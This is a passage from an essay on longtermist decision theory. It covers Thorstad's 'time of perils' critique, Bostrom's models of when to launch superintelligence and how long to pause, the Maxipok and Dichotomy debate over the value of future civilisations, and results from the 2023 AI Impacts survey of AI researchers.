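|---|---|---|---|---|---|
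| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to put great effort into surviving Saturday. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die even if they survive Saturday, so it makes more sense to enjoy the day.

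Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting risk to fall and finds them all too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser. International unity, for example, would make governments care about more of the people at risk. But some countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so unity could make survival matter at most twenty times as much to their governments.

A growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives another reason. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Thorstad replies that the dangers pessimists fear most come from new technology rather than consumption. Countries also tend to leave the cost of global safety to one another.

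The last reason is space settlement, which would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But natural risk is tiny compared with Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk this century, so removing it would hardly change the total. Thorstad doubts that a settlement on Mars would be safe from an AI able to conquer the Earth.

### AI as the way out

Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage its risks, but he sets the possibility aside as too complicated for the paper. This is, however, the most important case for the claim that AI decides the fate of the endowment.

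Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, breaks this argument into 18 premises, including that misaligned AI is a serious danger, that aligned AI could solve the other existential risks and keep them solved, and that the resulting future would be good. It considers a low probability reasonable for the whole argument, and warns that anyone who relies on it alone may be acting on a chance of less than 1 per cent. AI might make the world richer but no safer, or advance bioengineering faster than anyone can control it.

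An argument with eighteen premises can look less likely than it is. If each premise were 90 per cent likely, multiplying them together like Carlsmith's six steps would give about 15 per cent. If each were 75 per cent likely, the result would be about 0.6 per cent. But Rethink Priorities acknowledges that some of the premises may be unnecessary. Several are about why AI is dangerous, and if one of those is false, AI safety work is less valuable but humanity's prospects are better.

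*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies to Thorstad more directly by distinguishing dangers that last for as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers that come with a transition. If superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity when it first arrives and is safe afterwards, the chance of surviving it is 80 per cent, whether over one century or a thousand. Treating it as a 20 per cent risk in every century would give only an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries.

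Uncertainty about the rate of extinction also makes a long future more likely than a single estimate suggests. At Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is about 37 per cent. If the two rates are equally credible, the overall chance is the average of these two chances, about 18 per cent. Averaging the rates instead would give only 0.4 per cent, because it understates how much the lower rate contributes to the chance of survival.

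The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. Even the lower figure makes the stakes very high again. With a 5 per cent chance that risk falls to one in ten million after this century, halving the present risk of 20 per cent has an expected gain of about 50,000 *v*. Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, wealth and space therefore don't settle the matter, because a model in which risk falls can account for most of the expected value even if it is probably wrong.

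The 5 per cent is only the essayist's judgement, though, and a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence. The best support comes from the arguments about lock-in. An institution stable enough to keep its values for millions of years might also keep existential risk low for that long. But a dictatorship could do this as well as a democracy, so while such stability makes survival much more valuable, it also makes it important who is in control.

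How people reduce the risk also matters. Making advanced AI safe could lower this century's danger and end the time of perils. Banning it forever would remove the danger from AI but leave the others, and humanity would need another way to escape them. In these models, the value of a temporary pause depends on whether it improves the eventual transition enough to outweigh the other dangers humanity faces while waiting.

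### The same choice for people now alive

Bostrom returned to timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time counting only existing people. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence could enable medicine to hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, around 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

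If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Even with a 95 per cent chance of immediate death, the remaining 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 70 years, which is more than 40.

A more general version lets life after the launch be better as well as longer. Launching is then worthwhile when

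*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if superintelligence also doubled the quality of life.

The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on a very large gain in lifespan. It also assumes that everyone would receive the treatment, that the 1,000th year of life is worth as much as the 50th, and that nobody would suffer a fate worse than death. Finally, it assumes that people must choose now or never, although they could choose later.

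### How long to wait

The next model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction *g* each year, while people continue to die at the current rate. If the initial risk is *p*₀ and *k* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this gives zero or less, people should launch at once. The table applies the formula to several cases, using Bostrom's death rates.

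| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| **Risk at launch, after any wait** | **69%** | **19%** | **3.4%** | **1.0%** |

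The longest waits come when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast, and often pointless if it improves very slowly.

The last row shows that the initial risk affects only how long people wait, not the risk they finally accept. They should launch once another year of research would gain them less than they would lose to a year of ordinary deaths, which kill about 2.5 per cent of the population in this model. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, they should launch when the risk is 19 per cent.

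Bostrom then adds several complications and finds that they rarely change the general pattern of short waits, though they can change individual results a great deal. For example, if the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, people in the basic model should launch immediately. If they discount future years by 3 per cent annually, because they care less about later benefits, they should wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

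He also allows for most people valuing additional years less as their lives get longer. Few, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Allowing for this makes longer waits worthwhile, although the difference is moderate with the degree of caution he takes from health economics.

### Moving fast, then pausing

A fuller model divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and the time between building and deploying it. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which safety methods will still work on AGI. Once they have it, they can test it in confined conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" then, with very fast progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. After that, the remaining problems would be harder.

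Under these assumptions, a pause is most useful just after AGI arrives. The best length is often a few months or a few years. In many cases, people would do better to reach AGI sooner and spend some of the time saved on the pause. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The length of the pause can also depend on what researchers find. In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The test is crude, because a system with a 90 per cent risk would usually fail, but systems with risks of 10 and 20 per cent would both usually pass. It still helps people launch earlier when the system is fairly safe and wait longer when it isn't.

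All of this assumes that somebody can pause development at the right moment. A company with a lead over its rivals could pause, but Bostrom notes that such leads currently last only a few months. A government or an international agreement could hold a pause for longer, but with a greater danger that the pause would push research into secret or military projects, or never end. The advice to move fast is therefore risky by itself, because if competition prevents the pause, speeding up leads to an earlier and less safe launch.

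### Objections

Häggström objects that the paper ignores what existing people want. Most people care about what happens after they die, and many would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for the sake of living to 1,000. Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a gamble on humanity's behalf without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that the paper never mentions consent.

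Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another. An old person might accept a delay for the sake of a grandchild, but the grandchild might want superintelligence sooner to save the grandparent. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This answers only part of the objection. Concern for future generations is not offset in the same way, because people who don't yet exist can't die of old age while they wait.

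Even a little concern for the future can justify a much longer wait. If the risk of human extinction starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best launch date for existing people is 9.4 years away. The risk is then 19 per cent, and their average life expectancy, counting both possible outcomes, is about 910 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy, they could wait until almost 20 years from now, which would cut the risk by two-thirds, to about 6 per cent. They would still expect to live for more than 800 years.

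The model also treats a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 19 per cent of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Most of us would call the certain deaths a mass killing, however long the survivors lived. The risk of everyone dying could be worse, since it might leave nobody to have descendants. In reply to this kind of comparison, Bostrom has said that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a risky technology go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

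The main results also leave out the chance that people could live much longer without superintelligence. The paper does say that finding a way to slow ageing would favour a longer wait. If the rate of age-related decline were about to drop by 90 per cent, waiting 50 years would harm existing people less than waiting ten years does now. If specialised AI could produce treatments that slow ageing, people might get much of the benefit of superintelligence without the risk.

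Häggström's larger worry is that powerful readers, such as the heads of AI companies, will take the paper as permission to race ahead, while Bostrom can say that he was only working out the consequences of one moral view. The paper does state that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In discussions of the paper, Bostrom has defended studying the interests of existing people separately because they could be one part of a more complex moral view. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but it also means that nobody should act on the result before adding the other parts.

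### Why the two papers give different advice

In 2003, Bostrom told utilitarians to put safety first and hardly worry about speed, but in 2026 he argued that even very high risks can be worth taking to avoid delay. He could reach both conclusions without changing his mind about AI because he considered the interests of different groups of people in each paper.

The table uses the same assumptions about AI for both views. The initial risk is 50 per cent, it falls by 10 per cent a year, and a successful launch ends all other existential risks. The views differ only in how much is lost by waiting.

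| Who counts, and what waiting costs | Loss per year | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, who die at the current rate | 2.5% | 9 years | 19% |
| All future people, with other existential risks of 20% a century | about 0.2% | 30 years | 2% |
| All future people, with other existential risks of 1% a century | about 0.01% | 59 years | 0.1% |
| All future people, with no other risks, only lost galaxies | 1 in 5 billion | 184 years | 2 in a billion |

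Each year of delay means that one in forty existing people dies before receiving any of the benefits. For someone who counts all future people equally, those deaths are still tragedies, but they are a negligible part of what is at stake. The result in the last row should not be trusted, because it assumes that safety research keeps reducing the risk by 10 per cent a year for nearly two centuries, which is unlikely. If progress stalls, people have to accept a higher risk or give up on launching.

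*Astronomical Waste* already outlined the later argument. In its fourth part, Bostrom wrote that someone who counts only existing people should emphasize speed more. He thought there was at least a 1 per cent chance that some existing people would live to enjoy the resources of other galaxies. Someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, as the 2026 paper does in detail.

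On both views, a pause makes sense when the risk is high and another year of research would reduce it substantially, and the period just after AGI arrives is valuable if that is when researchers learn the most. The views differ on how long to wait. In the example, people who count only themselves and their contemporaries would launch after nine years, while those who also count future generations would wait decades longer.

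## Value theory: whether futures are either near-best or near-worthless

Simple models of risk and delay give every future that avoids catastrophe the same value. That is reasonable only if surviving civilisations turn out about equally good. If they could achieve anything from 2 to 98 per cent of the value possible, improving the future might matter as much as ensuring that civilisation survives.

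Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to focus on avoiding existential catastrophe. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that the vast size of the future makes every lasting change important, and an existential catastrophe is only one kind. The US Constitution, for example, could easily have been written differently but is now hard to change. If today's values and political systems shape the distant future in the same way, improving them could matter enormously even if humanity were certain to survive.

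In an e-mail reply that Beckstead published with the essay, Bostrom wrote that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be correct, but that a principle weakened to "maximize expected good" no longer guides anyone. He added that being permanently stuck in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. But he accepted that the concept of existential catastrophe would be less useful if plausible futures varied continuously in quality. He suggested that one reason to think they don't is that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track".

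### The assumption behind Maxipok

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and argues against it. Under Dichotomy, possible futures cluster at near-zero value and at very high value, with little probability in between, and no action could move an outcome outside the two clusters. If this is true, and differences within each cluster are small, people can improve the future only by making the high cluster more likely, which is what Maxipok recommends.

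Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) uses an example in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, achieves on average 10 per cent of the value of the best realistic future. The table compares this with a world in which survivors achieve 95 per cent, as Dichotomy would suggest. It sets the value of the best realistic future at 100.

| Average value if humanity avoids catastrophe | Expected value | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making every surviving future the best |
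|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 72 |
| 95 | 76 | 19 | 4 |

In the first world, improving surviving futures could gain 36 times as much as securing survival, while in the second, securing survival could gain almost five times as much as improving surviving futures. These are the largest possible gains, though, and people might find it far easier to reduce a specific danger than to improve a whole civilisation. Beckstead similarly calls the size of a problem only a weak reason to work on it.

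### Splitting an action's effect in two

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action *x* with a baseline action *b*, in which people waste the time or money they control. The change in expected value is

ΔEV = (*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>)

*P*<sub>x</sub> and *P*<sub>b</sub> are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under the action and the baseline. *K*<sub>x</sub> and *K*<sub>b</sub> are the expected values of the future if humanity avoids it. The first term, called existential impact, is the value of changing the odds of catastrophe. The second, trajectory impact, is the value of making catastrophe-free futures better or worse.

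The paper uses the example of a world in which terrorists could build bioweapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future without such a government is worth 1, the result is

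(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Maxipok favours the government because it improves the odds of survival, even though expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. If the government instead removed a 5 per cent risk, expected value would not change, and if it removed a 20 per cent risk, expected value would rise from 0.80 to 0.95.

The formula is harder to interpret for actions that greatly improve both survival and quality, as good work on AI might. Suppose a project raises the chance of survival from 50 to 100 per cent and the value of survival from 0.5 to 1. Expected value rises by 0.75, from 0.25 to 1. The formula attributes 0.25 of this gain to survival and 0.5 to trajectory. An equally valid version counts the improvement in quality first and reverses the two figures, so the split does not show that the project is mainly about trajectory.

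### Whether good societies converge

Dichotomy would be plausible if every reasonably good civilisation kept improving until it was close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough while the rest fly past. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would eventually achieve about 90 per cent.

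Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator with no rivals. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Cultural evolution would not push the dictator towards any particular kind of society either, because there would be no competitors.

An argument from economics suggests that such indifference might not matter much in a very rich world, because people's desire for personal comfort is easier to satisfy than their desire to do good. Suppose someone gets 1,000 × ln *x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars on themselves, and 0.001 units from each dollar they give to good causes. The last dollar of personal spending yields 1,000/*x* units, which falls to 0.001 when *x* reaches a million. Someone with a billion dollars would therefore give away 99.9 per cent of it, even with only a weak desire to do good.

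But some selfish desires have no natural limit. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive can stop once they succeed, but if many people want this, they could compete for resources forever. Generous people can also be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, cover planets with temples to their god.

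In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, one reader argued that people who want to do whatever is right should come to agree as they share evidence. Evidence would not reconcile people with fixed causes, such as someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows, and even people who agree could all be wrong.

Even if very few possible futures are near-best, people could still reach one by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Cotton-Barratt's essay *Beyond Maxipok* applies similar reasoning to civilisations. To get close to the best future, a civilisation must get many decisions right, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. Great futures are therefore probably ones where civilisation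 has a reliable way of making good decisions, and such a civilisation will probably get nearly everything right.

Forethought's toy model shows how much the split between near-best and near-worthless futures depends on the decisions behind them being linked. The model multiplies five independent factors, such as the treatment of digital minds and the diversity of ways of life, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is about 0.03, half of all futures score below 0.01, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. Most futures are therefore close to worthless, and there is no second cluster near the top. If one civilisation in ten had institutions good enough to score 0.95 on every factor, those civilisations would each score about 0.77 overall (0.95⁵) and form that second cluster.

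Even so, Cotton-Barratt doesn't think survival is enough, because he expects that many "fine" futures would be worth little compared with the great ones. He therefore adds to Maxipok the goal of moving towards "good reflective governance", meaning institutions that can work out what is valuable and correct their own mistakes. But he warns against committing to a particular design soon, because nobody yet knows what such institutions need, and leaving something out could be a permanent error.

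### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy could also be true if a near-best future were easy to achieve. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free and at peace, who can live on a restored Earth or beyond it. Hardly anyone would trade that for a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. This suggests that value has an upper limit and such a society would be near it.

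One way to express this is to make value a function that always rises with total wellbeing but never exceeds a fixed limit. With the function tanh, for instance, a total of 2 units gives 96 per cent of the maximum, and multiplying that total by a thousand adds less than 4 percentage points. Such a limit also prevents fanaticism about enormous gains, because no gain, however large, is worth pursuing if its probability is small enough.

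The limit on value must fall within a narrow range to support Dichotomy. If it is too high, many surviving civilisations will fall well short of it, and if it is too low, the world may be near it already and the astronomical stakes disappear. A limit on the value of the whole universe also means that the importance of helping people today could depend on how happy ancient societies or distant aliens were.

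If there are many aliens, the limit on value might make little difference in practice. Humanity's contribution would be a tiny step along the curve, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a tiny step. Doubling our contribution would then almost double the difference we make, as it would if value had no limit.

A defender can avoid this by limiting only the difference that humanity makes. Forethought finds that the result then depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose one star system's worth of flourishing gives a score of tanh(1), or about 0.76, and humanity settles 10²² systems. If we score good and bad separately, the good reaches the maximum of 1. A single system full of suffering then subtracts 0.76, leaving a total of 0.24. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, one such system barely lowers the score.

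Only the second method makes a near-best future easy to achieve. Forethought considers this method much less natural than the first, but many people may find it just as hard to accept the first method's implication that one system can cancel most of the value of all the others.

### Whether the best uses of resources are vastly better

Dichotomy might hold even if value has no limit and societies don't converge. Perhaps the best use of matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", is so much better than ordinary uses that any civilisation not producing it achieves almost nothing by comparison. If conscious pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. Their precise version requires that uses close to the best are on average more than a thousand times as valuable as ordinary good uses.

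The value of the future depends on what future people are likely to make, so the fact that most ways of arranging matter are worthless is not enough to show that most likely futures are near-worthless. Most arrangements of matter are not working cars either, but General Motors still makes working cars.

Human experience gives mixed evidence. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive light, sound and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation, and some evidence suggests that pleasure works similarly. Both patterns could be true, because pleasure might level off within each kind of experience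 while some kinds are far better than others.

MacAskill and Assadi also suggest imagining a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most people would probably prefer the first, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But they may be unable to imagine such an experience. Evolution made it easier for humans to feel terrible pain than great joy, perhaps because an animal can lose its whole future in minutes but can't gain anything comparable so quickly. Minds with a different history might be able to feel joy as intense as our worst pain.

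MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues more confidently that a small share of likely uses will be far better than the rest. The two positions are compatible because its argument doesn't require a thousandfold gap. A future could lose most of its possible value and still be much better than extinction.

### Dividing the universe among groups

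MacAskill and Assadi's first general objection applies even if valorium exists. Different groups might settle different parts of space and use them differently. If 30 per cent of the resources went to groups that used them in the best way and the rest produced little, the future would have about 30 per cent of the maximum value. People might be able to influence that share before settlement begins, and it could last if star systems are easy to defend.

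With a survival probability of 80 per cent, raising the well-used share from 30 to 31 per cent would add 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to expected value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. These figures leave out how hard each change would be to make.

A reader of *Against Maxipok* argued that division could support Dichotomy if there were very many groups. If each group had an independent 30 per cent chance of using its share well, a future with two equal groups could have 0, 50 or 100 per cent of the maximum value. With 10,000 equal groups, good and bad luck would average out, and the total would almost always be between 29 and 31 per cent. Survival until the division would then matter most, because nobody could do much to change the average afterwards.

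This gives a narrow cluster, but at 30 per cent of the best value instead of near it. People might still be able to change that average before the groups separate, for example by improving the values that all the groups inherit. The argument therefore supports Maxipok only if the average is also hard to change in advance.

Cotton-Barratt thinks trade makes intermediate futures less likely, presumably because groups that want different things from the same resources can often both gain from a deal. If value has a low upper limit, even a small share of resources, used well, might be enough to reach it, unless other groups used their shares to cause suffering.

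### Being unsure about Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi's second general objection is that nobody can be confident about any of this. Someone unsure whether the value of futures falls into two clusters or is spread out should average the two distributions, which leaves substantial probability in the middle. For example, a reform might add 5 points to the value of surviving futures if Dichotomy is false and nothing if it is true. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50 per cent chance should then expect the reform to add 2.5 points.

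A defender can reply that more is at stake if Dichotomy is true. If valorium exists, the best futures might be so much better that this possibility should dominate our decisions, even if it is unlikely. To test this, we need a common scale for moral theories that measure value differently. We could assume that every theory assigns the same value to the gap between the best possible future and an empty one. On that scale, the existence of valorium doesn't raise the stakes. We could instead assume that every theory assigns the same value to some ordinary harm, such as a stubbed toe. The stakes are then much higher if valorium exists.

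The second method leads to the familiar problem of fanaticism. If we give extra weight to a theory on which the best uses are 1,000 times better than ordinary ones, we should also consider theories on which they are 100,000 or ten billion times better. Our confidence in these theories probably falls more slowly than their stakes rise, so the most extreme ones would always get the most weight. MacAskill and Assadi regard this as a reason to distrust the method.

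Some people defend Maxipok without Dichotomy by arguing that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. That argument supports a narrower rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation originating from humanity survives. Work on AI alignment would lose much of its importance under this rule, because an AI that killed everyone would probably carry on a civilisation of its own.

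### Futures worse than extinction

The dichotomy between near-best and near-worthless futures leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. A civilisation that spread wild animals, abused digital minds or punished people excessively across many star systems might be much worse than an empty universe. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* criticises Forethought's five-factor model because every factor is positive, so no future in the model can be worse than extinction.

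The formula for existential and trajectory impact similarly omits some gains if some existential catastrophes are worse than others. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe with an average value of −50, on a scale where the best future is worth 100. A safeguard that raised this average to −10 would add 4 points of expected value. Neither term in the formula would include this gain, because the safeguard would not change the chance of catastrophe or improve the futures without one.

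Negative futures are especially difficult for views that limit how good a future can be, because a limit on how bad it can be seems much less plausible. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that would either end their civilisation painlessly or create ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. The paper gives this condition as a chance below 10 per cent, apparently reversing the two probabilities, but its point about scale still holds.

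If a flourishing solar system is already near the upper limit of value, while suffering can keep adding up across 10²² star systems, then the worst future is about 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. If the chance of that worst future is greater than one in 10²², humanity's survival has negative expected value, and extinction would be preferable. MacAskill and Assadi use this conclusion, which they don't recommend, to show that a limit on goodness may defeat Maxipok instead of supporting it.

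A view that limits how good a future can be, but not how bad, is still fanatical about losses because it lets tiny probabilities of enormous suffering dominate decisions. Someone who rejects fanaticism about gains should at least hesitate before accepting it about losses.

One reader doubted that vast numbers of miserable lives are likely, since beings who preferred death could end their lives. The reader saw one serious exception, which was suffering created deliberately to threaten altruists. The argument also doesn't cover beings who can't make that choice, such as farmed animals, or digital minds whose owner might prevent them from shutting themselves down.

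### Whether preventing future lives is a loss

On person-affecting views, failing to create future people may be no loss, because someone who never exists can't be deprived of the life they would have had. These views also shape Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence.

*Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (Finneron-Burns, 2021) makes a related criticism of Kaczmarek and Beard's argument that obligations to past generations give us reason to avoid extinction. Finneron-Burns objects that the argument assumes, without support, that existence is an important benefit. A defender of existential benefits might answer that creating someone to live in agony seems bad for that person, so creating someone to live well could be good for them. Many people accept the first judgement but reject the second, and they need to explain the difference.

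In *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, Beckstead defends concern for the distant future without assuming that adding people is valuable. If humanity survives, what we do now could affect how well a vast number of people live, and this matters more the more people there are. For someone who accepts this but sees no loss in people never being born, extinction is bad mainly for those alive when it happens, so existential impact shrinks while trajectory impact stays large. In the world-government case, they would have to weigh a 1 per cent chance of killing the present population against a 5 per cent loss for everyone born later.

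Very strict person-affecting views would also reject the claim about trajectory. Even small changes alter which children people have, so after a few generations a reform would result in different people existing instead of making the same people better off. To say that the reform made the future better, we must be willing to compare populations made up of different people.

People who agree that future lives matter still disagree about how to count them. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing. A critical-level view counts only the wellbeing each person has above a positive threshold and subtracts any shortfall below it. The table compares two invented futures that use the same resources, with the critical-level threshold set at 2.

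| | Fewer, happier people | More people with modest lives |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Wellbeing per person | 10 | 1 |
| Value on the total view | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Value on the critical-level view | 80 billion | −1 trillion |

A civilisation that chose the larger population would achieve ten times as much on the total view, but on the critical-level view it would create a future worse than extinction. Its citizens might be content in either case. Whether a future is near-best can therefore depend on which view is correct, even if people see no disaster to prevent.

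### Replies in defence of Maxipok

Cotton-Barratt, replying to *Against Maxipok* on the EA Forum, said that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it makes little sense to call it false. Bostrom had described it as at best a prima facie suggestion. A single failure, as in the world government case, doesn't refute a rule of thumb. Critics need to show that people would usually do better with another rule, and Cotton-Barratt thought the paper offered ideas for other projects without showing this.

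He also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggested that most things that could become permanent and move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10 per cent of the value it could otherwise have had, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves. In the world-government case, permanent authoritarian control would then probably destroy far more than 5 per cent of the future's value. If it destroyed 95 per cent, following Maxipok would also mean rejecting the government.

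Maxipok would still give the wrong answer if the loss was more than 1 per cent but too small to count as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe means losing at least half of the future's value, this covers losses between 1 and 50 per cent. The remaining dispute is about how often permanent changes fall in that range. Cotton-Barratt thinks they rarely do, though he accepts that dividing the universe equally between a good civilisation and a worthless one would be an exception.

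Another reader defended Maxipok on political grounds. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. Trying to settle that question could turn cooperation into a struggle for control.

It is also often harder to tell whether a trajectory change is good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives the example of a treaty on space resources. Signing one now might prevent an unfair scramble, but it could block a better treaty that superintelligence might help people write later. By contrast, anyone who expects the future to be good can be fairly sure that preventing extinction is an improvement.

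Others doubt that the choice between survival and quality arises often. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva argued that few projects predictably improve only one of them. In a forum debate, *Discussion Thread* (2025), Peter Wildeford said the distinction is less clear than people think, since much global catastrophic risk does not involve literal extinction. AI alignment, for instance, could both prevent a takeover and affect the values of the civilisation that follows.

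The overlap makes Maxipok more useful as a guide to existing AI safety work than readers might conclude from the paper's formal argument. It is less useful for choosing between two safe AI systems that would give power to different groups, or between two sets of legal rights for digital minds. If neither option threatens a catastrophe, Maxipok gives no basis for choosing between them, even though one might lead to a future several times as valuable.

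### Changes too small for the 2015 terms

MacAskill and Assadi propose the term "grand challenge" for an event where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is 500 times lower than the one for a catastrophe defined as the loss of half of expected value. Many existential risks qualify, because if the chance of survival is 80 per cent, changing it by 0.08 percentage points is enough. The category also includes decisions about digital rights, the ownership of space and the institutions that govern advanced AI, even when no available choice would be disastrous.

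A great many decisions may meet a threshold this low, and nobody can estimate the value of the future to one part in a thousand. Bostrom's complaint to Beckstead applies here too, since a broader principle is more likely to be right but less helpful for choosing what to do.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's vocabulary still leaves out changes to the future's value that are certain but proportionally small. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a certain loss of 1 per cent reduce expected value by the same amount, but only the first is an existential risk, and the second is not an existential catastrophe either. Likewise, a reform certain to make the whole future 5 per cent better would be worth as much as a 5 per cent chance of doubling the future's value. The chance of doubling counts as existential hope, but the reform would not be an existential eucatastrophe.

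## Forecasts, surveys and the behaviour of present AI systems

Arguments about value can show how much depends on advanced AI, but not how likely it is to go well or badly. To estimate that, researchers ask AI experts what they expect and study what existing systems have done.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The best-known survey to cover both very good and very bad outcomes is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, the group contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year and offered most of them $50 to take part. It had working addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15 per cent) responded. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100 per cent probability among five possible effects on humanity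 "in the long run".

| Effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people's lives quickly getting far better | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as everyone dying | 5% | 9% |

The medians add up to only 75 per cent, so they don't form a coherent forecast. The mean for "extremely good" is more than twice the median because a minority of respondents were very optimistic.

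In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), most respondents were not confident of either an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome, and 64 per cent gave some chance to both. Almost half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more, and most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave an extremely good one at least a 5 per cent chance.

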